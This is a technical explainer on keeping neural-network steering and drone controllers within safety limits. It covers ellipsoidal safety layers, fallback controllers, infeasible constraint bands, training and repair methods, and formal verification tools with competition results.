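Some limits on several commands have curved boundaries. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, consider permitted sets shaped like an ellipsoid, which is an ellipse when there are two commands. If v is the centre and the matrix M sets the size and shape, a command u is permitted when

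g(u) = (u − v)ᵀ M (u − v) ≤ 1

Their layer starts at the centre, which is always permitted, and takes a fixed number of steps. Each step calculates

new u = u − γ[(u − n) + 2m g(u)^(k−1) M(u − v)]

The first term in the brackets pulls u towards the network's command n. The second pushes it back towards the centre, and as k increases from step to step, this push becomes more concentrated near the boundary. Findeisen and colleagues proved that u never leaves the ellipsoid if

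m ≥ max(0, √g(n) − 1) / (2λ_min) and 0 < γ ≤ 1 / (1 + (4k − 2)mλ_max)

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. The layer can therefore stop after any number of steps and still return a permitted command.

The steering band is a one-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at −0.82° and a half-width of 0.38°, so M is 1/0.38², or 6.9. For an output of +0.80°, √g(n) is 4.26, the smallest permitted m is 0.24 and the largest first step γ is 0.235. The first step moves the command by 0.235 × 1.62° = 0.38°, from the centre to the band's upper edge at −0.44°.

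Elongated ellipses need more steps. The researchers tested the layer on a simulated drone in a maze, where an ellipse defined the permitted accelerations. Across about 740 forbidden commands, the average distance from the exact projection fell from 1.4 m/s² after one step to 0.1 m/s² after ten.

The layer is small enough for cheap hardware. The drone's network and safety layer, compiled for an Arm Cortex-M4F microcontroller, together occupied about 36 KiB of flash memory and had a RAM budget of less than 5 KiB. On a laptop processor, computing one command took a median of 22 microseconds.

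The layer also helped when the network's output was out of date. In one test, the first command stayed frozen for ten extra control intervals, and without the layer the drone hit a wall in more than half the flights. With the layer there were no collisions, because it kept correcting the old command using the current state. In another test, gusts pushed some flights out of their planned region even though every applied command was permitted, because the guarantee assumes no wind.

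### Switching to a fallback controller

A monitor can also stop the network from steering altogether. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, which combines a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller and a monitor that chooses between them. The safe controller doesn't have to drive as well as the network. In the example, it might only stop the drift and return the car to the middle of the lane.

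The hard part is deciding when to switch to the fallback. Suppose the monitor waits until the car is 0.20 m from the edge. If the network holds +0.80° from 0.40 m onwards, a drift of 0.5 m/s grows to 1.0 m/s by then. With the usual delay of 0.1 seconds, the car needs another 0.27 m to stop drifting, so it crosses the line even though the fallback works perfectly. The monitor must therefore predict where the car could go. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests basing the decision on real-time reachability analysis, which calculates the car's possible future states within the available computing time.

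In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues verified a monitor's rules in advance for an off-road military vehicle. They proved that safe actions keep the vehicle in safe states, and that every safe state has a safe action available until the vehicle reaches its waypoint. The proof took several months of work, but the monitor needs negligible computation because it only evaluates a few inequalities. If the network's action fails the check, the system substitutes a safe one.

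The safety net worked in a simple simulation but not on the real vehicle. The proof assumed that the steering responds instantly, but the real vehicle's steering was slower and less accurate. The team retrained the network in a more realistic simulation, but the safety net still relied on the old model.

A fallback also needs to be independent of the network it replaces. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that the two controllers may share sensors, power, processors, memory and timing. If both use the same wrong lane position, switching between them doesn't help. Running two similar networks isn't enough either, because learned components often have faults in common (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026).

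### When no permitted command exists

Suppose the lane-edge limit requires at least 0.44° of inward steering, but a car alongside triggers another limit that allows at most 0.20°. The lower end of the band is −0.20° and the upper end is −0.44°, so the band is empty.

A clamp still returns a number when the lower limit (−0.20°) is above the upper limit (−0.44°). The form given earlier, min(−0.44, max(−0.20, angle)), returns −0.44°. If the maximum is on the outside instead, the clamp returns −0.20°. The order of the two operations therefore decides whether the lane edge or the other car has priority. ConstraintNet's formula would return a value between −0.44° and −0.20°, which breaks both limits. Its follow-object controller has the same weakness if avoiding the car ahead takes harder braking than the standard allows, because a_max then falls below a_min.

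The software should therefore check for an empty band before it calculates a command. For a projection with one safety constraint, Autenrieb and colleagues add up the most that each command could contribute and compare the total with the requirement b. In the example, full inward steering provides 3 m/s² and the limit requires 1.1 m/s², which leaves 1.9 m/s². If the total is below b, no solution exists and the software has to choose a command based on the designer's priorities. If the total is high enough but the solver fails, the code can apply the full correction. Rounding can leave a few cases near the boundary unresolved, so the software needs a planned response for those too.

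Designers can rule out some empty bands in advance. The three constraints in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) always have a common solution, because an automation command of zero satisfies all of them. Similarly, −1.20° satisfies the lane-edge limit in every tier of the example table.

Other proofs are harder to apply to a car. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) proves that a solution always exists for one system in which the command sets the acceleration, but that command has no upper limit. For vehicles with limited inputs, Gacsi and colleagues use the backup set method, which guarantees safety in only part of the original safe region.

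To detect conflicts, the log should include both ends of the band before any clamping, the rule that set each end, the solver's status and the spare authority. Spare authority that often approaches zero is an early warning of an empty band.

### When the steering can't move fast enough

A band can contain permitted angles that the wheels can't reach in time. In the earlier example, the wheels needed 0.19 seconds to turn from +0.52° to −0.44°. With ten updates a second, they reach only +0.02° on the first update and get to −0.44° on the second.

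Autenrieb and colleagues' projection limits the change in each command as well as its value. The emptiness check then covers only the angles that the wheels can reach before the next update. In a simulation of an aircraft with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move, all 2,200 projections had a solution. If the check fails in a car, the code should send the reachable angle closest to the band and record the failure.

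A log of commands alone would miss this problem, because it would show a compliant −0.44° while the wheels still pointed outwards. Engineers also need to log the measured wheel angle and how long the wheels take to comply after each change of band. If that time is regularly longer than the delay used to calculate the bands, the tiers have to begin earlier.

### When the state estimate selects the wrong tier

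None of these methods can correct a wrong measurement. If the example car is 0.30 m from the edge but the software measures 0.45 m, the software uses the outermost tier. The clamp then changes the network's output from +0.80° to +0.52° instead of −0.44°, and the log records the limit as correctly enforced.

A sudden error is fairly easy to find. At a drift of 0.5 m/s, the distance should shrink by 0.05 m in 0.1 seconds. If it shrinks by 0.15 m, at least one measurement is wrong. At every update, the software should log the difference between predicted and measured distance, along with the chosen tier and the raw sensor values.

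A constant error passes this test, and comparing both lane edges may not reveal it either. If a camera has shifted sideways, the measured distance to one lane edge is too large and the distance to the other is too small by the same amount, so their sum is still correct. Finding this kind of error requires a second source, such as a position from a detailed map, and a log of how far it differs from the camera's measurements.

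### When the limit hides a bad network

A car may stay in its lane only because the safety layer corrects a poor controller. In the drone experiment by Findeisen and colleagues, every flight with an untrained network hit a wall when the safety layer was off. With the layer on, no flight hit a wall, but none reached the goal. The layer still corrected about two fifths of the commands from a network trained on the full dataset. Many of those corrections may not have been needed to prevent a collision, because the ellipse also excludes some harmless commands.

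In one flight, the layer also stopped the drone before a bend, after the researchers added it to a network that had trained without it. Because the network's inputs stayed the same, the network repeated its command, and the layer again reduced the command to zero. A monitor that checks only for collisions would classify this flight as safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether a command still allows the vehicle to complete its mission.

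Engineers should log the network's original output next to the applied command so they can judge the network separately from the limit. In the example, the clamp changes the command by 1.24°. The share of corrected commands and the average correction, broken down by tier, show how much the car depends on the limit. A rise in either after a software update suggests the new network is worse, even if the car's path looks the same. The log should also include progress along the route, so engineers can find cases where the same correction repeats while the car stands still. In simulation, they can switch the limit off and see where the network would have steered the car.

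## Training a controller that respects the limits

If a network often breaks its limits, the clamp determines much of the steering. Engineers can reduce the number of corrections by penalising violations during training, training the network with the enforcement layer attached, or adjusting the weights of a trained network until its known violations disappear.

| Method | When it suits | What it guarantees |
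|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the training loss | Other code will enforce the limits in the car | Nothing about any single output |
| Training through the enforcement layer | The layer will stay in the car and often changes the network's commands | Every command obeys the layer's hard limits while the layer is in place |
| Repair of a finished network | The network drives well apart from some known violations | The limits hold at the states used for the repair |

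### Penalties in the loss

Ghosh and colleagues built an early version of the penalty method in 2018. To teach their network the lane-edge rule, which points the wheels back towards the middle beyond track position 0.75, they trained it to minimise

total loss = data loss + λ × logic loss

The data loss measures the squared difference from the recorded driving. The logic loss falls as the rules come closer to being true, which they measure with a truth value between 0 and 1. For a rule that an output y must not exceed c, the truth value is

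1 − (max(0, y − c) / D)²

where D is the width of the output's range.

In the example tier from 0.20 to 0.40 m, a car drifting outwards at 0.1–0.5 m/s must steer between −1.20° and −0.44°. If the network's output range is 2.40° wide, an output of +0.80° gives the upper limit a truth value of 0.73. An output of −0.34°, which breaks the limit by 0.1°, gives 0.998, so small violations are barely penalised. Ghosh and colleagues chose to square the distance past the limit because this form trains well. The plain distance would leave the gradient undefined at the limit, and an exponential form gives very weak gradients once the rule is broken.

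Like a squared penalty on a slack variable, this one leaves a violation behind whenever the recordings disagree with the rule. Suppose the recorded driver kept the wheels straight in this tier. If the loss is the squared steering error plus λ times the squared violation, both in degrees, the best output is

y = −0.44λ/(1 + λ)

This is −0.22° for λ = 1, −0.40° for λ = 10 and −0.436° for λ = 100, but it never reaches the limit of −0.44°. With a penalty proportional to the violation, it would reach the limit at λ = 0.88. But this calculation covers only one state, and a real network has to fit thousands of states with the same weights.

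To measure how well the network had learned the rule, Ghosh and colleagues added up the angle by which the wheels pointed the wrong way in every frame beyond 0.75, and called the total "danger". A 5° mistake adds ten times as much to this total as a 0.5° mistake, whereas a count of violations would treat them equally. However, ten frames at 0.5° give the same total as one frame at 5°, so an engineer also needs to look at the largest single violation.

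Networks were trained with different values of λ to imitate recordings of a simple controller on ten simulated tracks. As λ rose, the steering error and the danger fell. The rule probably helped the network imitate the recordings because the recorded controller seldom broke it. When λ was too high, though, the danger rose again in the part of the network that learned the rules.

The training data for the two-lane toy problem included moves that broke the rules. The car had to pass an obstacle by choosing to go straight, left or right at each of ten positions. In the data, it chose the best action 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The forbidden turn therefore had an initial probability of about 0.1, which the penalty cut to 0.0093.

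A controller that sampled its actions from the trained network's probabilities would still have a 61% chance of taking the forbidden turn at least once in 100 decisions. No value of λ could reduce the turn's probability to zero, because the network's last layer is a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability.

The penalty also has no effect if the data contain no states where the rule applies. In that case, the method of Ghosh and colleagues counts the rule as satisfied. This matters for lane-edge limits because recordings contain little driving near the edge. Computing the penalty doesn't require knowing what a human driver would have done, so an engineer can generate thousands of states between 0.20 and 0.40 m from the edge, run the network on each one and penalise any output above −0.44°.

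Vehicle can generate this penalty from the specification. But the loss is only an average over the training states, so even if it is low, the verification tool still has to check the finished network.

### Why a clamp can block learning

Training with the clamp that will be used in the car can stop the network from learning at all. The reason to include it is that the network would then learn from the commands that actually reach the wheels.

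Suppose the network outputs +0.80° in the example tier, the clamp changes this to −0.44°, and the expert steered −0.60°. Training adjusts the weights according to how the loss changes when the output changes slightly. If the output falls from +0.80° to +0.70°, the clamped command is still −0.44°, so the loss doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and training leaves the output where it is.

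Projecting several commands together blocks less of the gradient, because when one constraint is active, the projected command can still move along the boundary and training can improve it in that direction. However, Xiong and colleagues note that gradients through an optimisation layer can become uninformative for some combinations of active constraints.

The usual remedy is to add the size of the correction to the loss. In the example, the correction is 1.24°, and it shrinks as the network's output approaches the band. Lowering the output therefore reduces the loss, even though the clamped command doesn't change.

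### ChassisOptNet

Xiong and colleagues trace layers of this kind to OptNet, which made it possible to train a network through an optimisation problem, and to BarrierNet, which put barrier conditions into such a layer inside a neural controller. Their own system, ChassisOptNet, steers a simulated car with both its front and rear wheels. It applies three kinds of constraint:

- Limits on the commands themselves. Each steering angle and its rate of change must stay within fixed bounds.
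- Limits that combine the command with the car's motion. The force on each tyre must stay within the available grip, minus a reserve. With a reserve of 0.15, a tyre that uses half its grip for braking may use at most √(1 − 0.15 − 0.5²), or 77%, for steering.
- Limits on the car's motion. The sideslip angle, between where the car points and where it is going, and the yaw rate, at which it rotates, must stay inside a diamond-shaped region called the handling envelope. A car at half its maximum sideslip may use at most half its maximum yaw rate. A barrier condition turns this into a limit on steering.

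These constraints keep the car from skidding or spinning, while the controller learns to follow the path from the training loss. None of the constraints involves the lane, but a designer could add a lane-edge band as another inequality on the front steering angle.

The network outputs ten pairs of front and rear steering angles, one for each of the next ten time steps. A quadratic programme finds the permitted pair closest to the first one. The vehicle model then predicts the car's motion, which sets the constraints for the second programme. This repeats for all ten steps. If a correction in the first step makes the third step harder, the gradient passed back to the network can therefore reflect that. In the car, the controller applies only the first pair and then repeats the calculation.

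Each programme has 14 variables, which are the two steering angles and 12 slack variables for the tyre and handling limits. The limits on steering angle and steering rate have no slack.

Training has two stages. In the first, which lasts 160 epochs, the enforcement layer is off and the network imitates a model predictive controller. This conventional controller uses a vehicle model to plan a short series of commands, then applies the first one. The researchers kept only the controller's successful runs, 181 in all, at speeds of 30–60 km/h.

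The second stage lasts 340 epochs and adds several penalties while the network continues to imitate the expert. The most direct penalty pulls the network's command towards the corrected command, but only when the predicted sideslip, yaw rate or tyre force is too high. The threshold depends on the expert, so if the expert left the handling envelope during a manoeuvre, the network may do so too, up to a set margin. Other penalties discourage growing risk, poor tracking in tight bends and the use of slack.

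The researchers then tested four versions of the controller in simulated emergency lane changes at 80–90 km/h:

| Version | Largest lateral error | Largest sideslip | Largest yaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.46 m | 8.0° | 23.6° per second |
| Network with a fixed filter | Over 3 m | – | – |
| Network with the differentiable layer, without joint training | 1.87 m | 9.5° | 14.1° per second |
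| ChassisOptNet with joint training | 0.34 m | 8.6° | 25.7° per second |

Adding the fixed safety filter to a network that had trained without it made the driving much worse, and the car failed to complete the manoeuvres. The filter probably stopped the car from turning quickly enough to follow the lane change. It kept the yaw rate to at most 14.1° per second, while the two most accurate versions reached about 24° and 26° per second.

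The example car has 0.85 m of room on each side, so it would stay in its lane with an error of 0.34 m but cross the line by about a metre with an error of 1.87 m.

Compared with the network alone, joint training reduced the error but increased the mean sideslip from 1.7° to 2.4°. More sideslip isn't necessarily dangerous, but it leaves less room before the car reaches its handling limit. In tests at 65–80 km/h, faster than anything in its training data, the controller also had a smaller maximum lateral error than a model predictive controller (0.18 m versus 0.22 m) but a larger maximum sideslip (5.0° versus 1.9°).

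It is less clear how much of the improvement came from sending gradients through the layer. Xiong and colleagues penalise the difference between the network's command and the corrected one, but they treat the corrected command as a fixed number, so this penalty sends no gradient through the quadratic programmes. In the reported set-up, only the slack penalty appears to do so. Its weight is 10⁻⁷ and the main correction penalty's is 0.03, though the two are hard to compare because some of the slacks are forces and the corrections are angles. The extra penalties may explain most of the gain. If so, an engineer could get much of the benefit from a simpler layer without gradients by training the network to need smaller corrections.

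The slack variables also rule out a strict guarantee that the car stays within the tyre and handling limits. In a turn on a slippery road, the jointly trained controller briefly left the handling envelope. The researchers add that their vehicle model is simplified and that the layer assumes it knows the car's state. They have not yet tested the system on a real car or shown that it runs in real time.

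A designer can still guarantee that the steering stays within its band by giving the band no slack, provided the band is never empty. The layer enforces this, so the guarantee no longer holds if the layer is removed after training to save computing time.

### Imitation with a stability condition

Training can also include a condition on how the car moves afterwards. Yin and colleagues did this with their small lane-keeping network, which imitates a model predictive controller. They wanted a set of starting states from which the car returns to its path without breaking the safety condition.

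Their method first encloses each neuron's tanh curve between two straight lines. The curve is nearly straight for small inputs and flattens for large ones. If a neuron's input stays between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0.76 times the input and the input itself. Any conclusion that holds for every curve between the two lines also holds for the real neuron.

The method then looks for a matrix P such that the function V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is the list of state values, decreases at every time step. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. Because V keeps falling, a car that starts inside the ellipsoid stays there. If the ellipsoid also fits within the bounds on position, heading and their rates, such a car never breaks those bounds.

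Training balances imitation against the size of this ellipsoid:

minimise η₁ × imitation loss − η₂ × log det(P⁻¹)

A higher η₂ favours a larger safe region. When the researchers raised it from 100 to 500, the determinant rose from 543 to 663. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the safe region grew by about 10%, but the car's path and steering moved further from the expert's.

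A less accurate copy of an expert controller can be safer. In a separate test on a model aircraft, both networks had larger proven safe regions than the expert they imitated.

For the car, the proof assumes a linear model and a straight road, and does not account for errors in the model. The safety condition also allows lateral offsets of up to 2 m, so a designer would have to reduce this limit to 0.85 m for the example lane. A network that satisfies this condition could still go outside the bands in the tier table.

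The algorithm also has a numerical weakness, because it improves the network and the ellipsoid in turn and may stop before they fully agree. In the two car experiments it stopped with remaining differences of 0.14 and 0.08, so the conditions it satisfied were for a slightly different network from the one it produced. An engineer can fix this by recalculating the ellipsoid for the finished weights, which is much easier because the weights no longer change.

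Imitation also depends on how training scores a steering error. Suppose the example car is 0.125 m from the edge, drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s, and the expert steers 0.4° inwards to stop the drift exactly at the edge. A network that holds 0.6° stops the drift 4 cm short of the edge, while one that holds 0.2° needs 0.25 m and crosses it. Both differ from the expert by 0.2°, so the usual squared error is the same for both.

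*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the network's steering command by its consequences. The expert is made to start with that command and plan the remaining steps as well as it can, and the score is the resulting increase in total cost. The increase is zero only if the network chose the expert's own command. The expert solves an extra planning problem for each command it scores, which slows training but adds no computation in the car.

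Their method also addresses the shortage of data near the lane edge by letting the network drive and having the expert supply the right command for the states the network reaches. A half-trained network could drive dangerously, so Vu and colleagues let a network drive only if it passes a stability test. If a training step would make the network fail the test, the software moves the weights back to values that pass. The researchers tried the finished controller on a physical vehicle.

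### Repairing a finished network

Sometimes a network drives well but breaks its limits in a few states. Retraining it could remove those violations but create others. Repair changes the weights as little as possible while requiring the outputs to obey the limits at a chosen list of states.

A small example shows how this works and what can go wrong. Suppose the last layer of the steering network receives the values of two neurons, p and q, and calculates

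steering = 0.4p + 0.2q

In one state of the example tier, p is 1 and q is 0.5. The steering is +0.50°, and the limit is −0.44°. The repair may change both weights and add a constant, and it should keep the largest change as small as possible. The best solution lowers all three numbers by 0.376:

steering = 0.024p − 0.176q − 0.376

This gives exactly −0.44° in the faulty state. But if both neurons are at zero when the car is in the middle of the lane, the repaired network steers −0.38° where the old one kept the wheels straight. That steering angle produces a lateral acceleration of nearly 1 m/s².

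For this reason, *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) minimises both the original training loss and the largest weight change. The list of states includes ordinary driving, so a solution that worsens the steering in the middle of the lane has a high loss.

They change one layer at a time. Changing the last layer is an ordinary quadratic programme. Earlier layers are harder because of the neurons after them. A common type, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one, so the optimiser has to determine whether each neuron is on or off in every listed state. With 32 neurons and 150 states, that makes up to 4,800 on-or-off choices.

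The limit at each state can be any linear inequality on the output. Barrier conditions qualify, even though they are not linear in the vehicle state, because the state is fixed at each point. One test used a barrier condition to repair a network that drove a simulated robot towards a goal but had never learned to avoid an obstacle. After the repair, the robot slowed down near the obstacle and went around it. A second condition required progress towards the goal but had slack, so it was relaxed where the two conflicted.

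Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, compared this kind of repair with ordinary training. Their network sets the ankle angle of a powered artificial leg from sensors on the thigh and shin. They repaired it with 150 samples and tested it on 2,000 others. For comparison, they labelled the faulty samples by hand with permitted angles and used them either to retrain the network from scratch or to fine-tune it with a small learning rate. The table shows what share of the violations in the test data each method removed:

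| Limit | Repair | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum angle | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Maximum change from one step to the next | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Forbidden ankle angles for certain thigh angles | 93% | 76% | 72% |

The limit in the last row is the most like a steering band because it depends on the state. Repair also had its largest advantage there. Repair caused new violations in fewer than 0.2% of the samples that had been safe, compared with up to 2.5% for fine-tuning. For the first two limits, a person also walked for ten minutes using the repaired controller, which stayed within the limits.

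Repair took about eight minutes for the state-dependent limit, while fine-tuning took 18 seconds. On a network with 256 neurons in each layer, the researchers stopped the solver after ten hours and used the best solution it had found. Changing only ten neurons in a layer of 64 took 30 minutes and gave nearly as good a result as a full repair, which took six hours, but some choices of ten neurons had no solution.

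Repairing only the last layer is fast, but often no change to that layer alone can enforce the limit. This was the case for the second and third limits on the artificial leg.

### From repaired states to a whole tier

Even the best method failed to remove 7% of the violations of the state-dependent limit in the test data. The repair guarantees the limit only at the states on its list. In the small example, the repaired layer steers exactly −0.44° when p is 1 and q is 0.5. In a neighbouring state of the same tier, where p is 1 and q is 0.2, it steers −0.39° and still breaks the limit.

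Setting the repair limit slightly inside the real one, at −0.50° for example, would fix this neighbour. But neither this margin nor more samples would prove anything about the states in between.

In *Safe-by-Repair*, Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) tried to repair a controller at one faulty state outside a region that a tool had already verified, while protecting that region. They used a network that switches between many linear functions, each with its own weights. Changing one function mostly affects the states where the network uses it, so a repair can stay local, whereas one weight in an ordinary network can influence the output everywhere.

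The example is a simulated car that travels at 0.3 m/s and must not pass a boundary at 3 m. They corrupted 25 of the 1,850 training samples so that the network steered the car over the boundary from 2.999 m. The repair took about eight seconds and kept the car inside the boundary. However, the protection for the verified region covers only seven time steps of 0.01 seconds, during which the car moves 2 cm.

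With the published numbers, the repaired function also commands a rotation of about 570° per second in the faulty state, which no car can achieve. The car is so close to the boundary in that state that only an extremely fast turn could save it. A designer should therefore check that the car's actual steering can recover from each state on the repair list. If it can't, the network has to steer differently before the car reaches that state.

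Majd and colleagues propose alternating their repair with a verification tool to cover a whole tier. The tool searches the tier for a state where the network breaks its limit, the repair corrects the network at that state, and the tool searches again. If the tool finds no more violations, the limit holds throughout the tier.

The repair loop may never finish, because fixing a violation at one state can cause one at another. The published version passes only the newest violations to the next repair, so a later repair could undo an earlier one. Keeping all the earlier states on the list prevents this, but each one adds yes-or-no choices to a problem that can already take hours to solve.

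## Verifying that a network obeys its bands

To prove that a network obeys a band, a tool searches for a violation at each end, as Marabou did in the cross-wind example. For the tier from 0.20 to 0.40 m with an outward drift of 0.1–0.5 m/s, one query checks whether any state in the tier makes the network steer further outwards than −0.44°, and a second checks whether any makes it steer further inwards than −1.20°.

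Each query has three possible outcomes:

- Proved: the tool has ruled out a violation at every state in the tier.
- Counterexample: the tool has found a state where the network leaves its band.
- Timed out: the tool has done neither within the time allowed, so the network may or may not obey the band.

The query given to a solver describes a violation of the bands, so solvers usually print "unsat" when they have proved that the network obeys them and "sat" when they have found a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it.

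### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network takes only the distance to the edge d, in metres, and calculates the steering angle in degrees as

u = 0.3 − 2·ReLU(0.6 − d) − ReLU(d)

The network is small enough to verify by hand, but it couldn't drive a car because it steers inwards even in the middle of the lane.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each part of the network separately. Between 0.20 and 0.40 m from the edge, both ReLUs range from 0.20 to 0.40. The steering angle would be highest if both were 0.20, which gives 0.3 − 2 × 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.30°. That is above the limit of −0.44°, but it isn't a counterexample, because no distance produces it. The first ReLU is 0.20 only at 0.40 m, and the second only at 0.20 m.

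The tool therefore splits the tier and tries again:

| Distance to edge | Lowest ReLU(0.6 − d) | Lowest ReLU(d) | Upper bound on steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.40 m | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.30° | Inconclusive |
| 0.20–0.30 m | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.50° | Proved |
| 0.30–0.40 m | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.40° | Inconclusive |
| 0.30–0.35 m | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.50° | Proved |
| 0.35–0.40 m | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.45° | Proved |

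The three proved pieces cover the whole tier, so the network never steers further outwards than −0.44° there. The true maximum is −0.50°, at 0.40 m. The other end of the band can be checked without splitting the tier, because the lowest possible angle is 0.3 − 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = −0.90°, well above the −1.20° limit.

If the constant in the network were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the steering at 0.40 m would be −0.40°, and the tool could report that state as a counterexample.

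A time-out can happen even when the network obeys its limit. For this network, the upper bound exceeds the true maximum of a piece by 0.01° for every centimetre of the piece's width. If the limit were exactly −0.50°, the bound for the piece ending at 0.40 m would stay slightly above the limit however narrow the piece became, and the tool would keep splitting until it ran out of time. A network that stays well inside its band is much easier to verify, so training with a slightly tighter limit than the real one helps.

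### Bound propagation

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it treats the two ReLUs as independent, even though both depend on the same distance. Better tools carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Both ReLUs are positive throughout this tier, so the network simplifies to u = d − 0.9, and the maximum of −0.50° follows without splitting.

A ReLU that switches between zero and positive within the tier is harder to handle. In the outermost tier, from 0.40 to 0.85 m, ReLU(0.6 − d) is positive up to 0.60 m and zero beyond it. CROWN, the method behind several leading tools, replaces such a ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For an upper bound on this network's steering, only the lower line matters, and any line sz with a slope s between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z). This gives

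u ≤ 0.3 − 2s(0.6 − d) − d

With a slope of 0, the bound's highest value in the tier is −0.10°, and with a slope of 1 it is −0.05°. With a slope of 0.5, the distance cancels out and the bound is −0.30° everywhere, which is the true maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights.

When the best lines are still too loose, the tool splits the problem, as in the hand-worked proof. It can split an input's range or split a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases. It then bounds each part and splits again only where the result is inconclusive. This procedure is called branch and bound.

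### Exact search

Exact methods don't approximate the ReLUs at all. Like the repair method, they treat each one that can switch as a yes-or-no choice. For the outermost tier, let z be 0.6 − d, which lies between −0.25 and 0.20, let y be the ReLU's output, and let a be either 0 or 1. Four linear constraints then describe the ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.20a, y ≤ z + 0.25(1 − a)

The constraints force y to equal z if a is 1 and to be zero if a is 0. A mixed-integer solver can then maximise the steering angle subject to these constraints. The steering is d − 0.9 with the ReLU on, for distances d up to 0.60 m, and 0.3 − d with it off, from 0.60 m onwards. Both cases peak at −0.30°, so the maximum is exact.

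Each ReLU that can switch doubles the number of cases, so 20 of them give about a million. Solvers avoid checking most of these by using bounds to discard whole groups. NeuralSAT, a current solver, also borrows a technique from logic solvers. When it finds an impossible combination of ReLU states, it records that combination and skips other cases that contain it.

Exact solvers and bound propagation now overlap a great deal. Given enough time, bound propagation with splitting can also settle most queries, and the leading tools call an exact solver for some smaller networks. In practice, exact solvers do a lot of work on each case, while bound propagation does a little work on many cases at once, which suits graphics processors.

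### How the queries multiply

The tier table with drift as its second key has four rows and two columns. In the last row, the band can shrink to a single angle. If the enforcing code handles that row, the other six bands need 12 queries. A network that distinguishes left from right needs these queries for both edges, for a total of 24. Three speed ranges raise the total to 72, and three ranges of road curvature raise it to 216.

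State variables also make each query harder. If a proof needs every input range cut into quarters, one input gives 4 pieces, four inputs give 256 and six give 4,096. Branch and bound reduces the number of pieces by splitting only where it has to, as in the toy example, which needed three pieces instead of four, but the number still grows with each new input.

The designer can run fewer queries by merging tiers that have similar bands and checking the stricter band over both. This works only if the network stays inside the stricter band throughout the merged tier, which may require more training.

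### What current tools can handle

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 queries in the main track. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a time-out, and they lost 150 points for a wrong result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 94% of the queries on a cloud computer with a single graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and the organisers recorded no wrong results for it.

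The results below are for α,β-CROWN:

| What the network does | Parameters | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Steers a taxiing aircraft, with an image generator in front | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Classifies small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifies images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
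| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Classifies large photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the closest match to a steering network that works from measured states. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools have now settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winning tool took about two seconds on many of them. If a steering network of similar size were as easy to verify, its 216 queries would take around seven minutes at about two seconds each.

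Splitting accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It settled only 92 of the 186 queries.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the table, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Each query about photographs covers only changes to one picture, and some change a single pixel, so these queries don't show that a tool could verify a camera network of 138 million parameters across a whole tier.

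VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's standard format for writing queries, allows nonlinear limits, so an engineer may be able to check a barrier condition directly instead of replacing it with a table or a straight line. Support still varies between tools. In a new set of 50 nonlinear queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN settled all of them, but only five tools scored any points.

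### How far to trust a proof

Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one for the winner. The winner's error was in SoundnessBench, a set of queries built to contain counterexamples that standard searches miss. In most other sets, nobody knows the correct result in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

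A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but results on this query set can't confirm it, because the set's creators had removed most queries with known counterexamples.

Some tools report that a network stays within its limit without strictly proving it. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs and reports "unsat" if they stay within the limit. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox matched the best tools on the taxiing aircraft and gave two wrong results on another set. An engineer who needs a guarantee therefore has to know how the tool works, and would do well to run a second tool that uses a different method. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that separate software can check.

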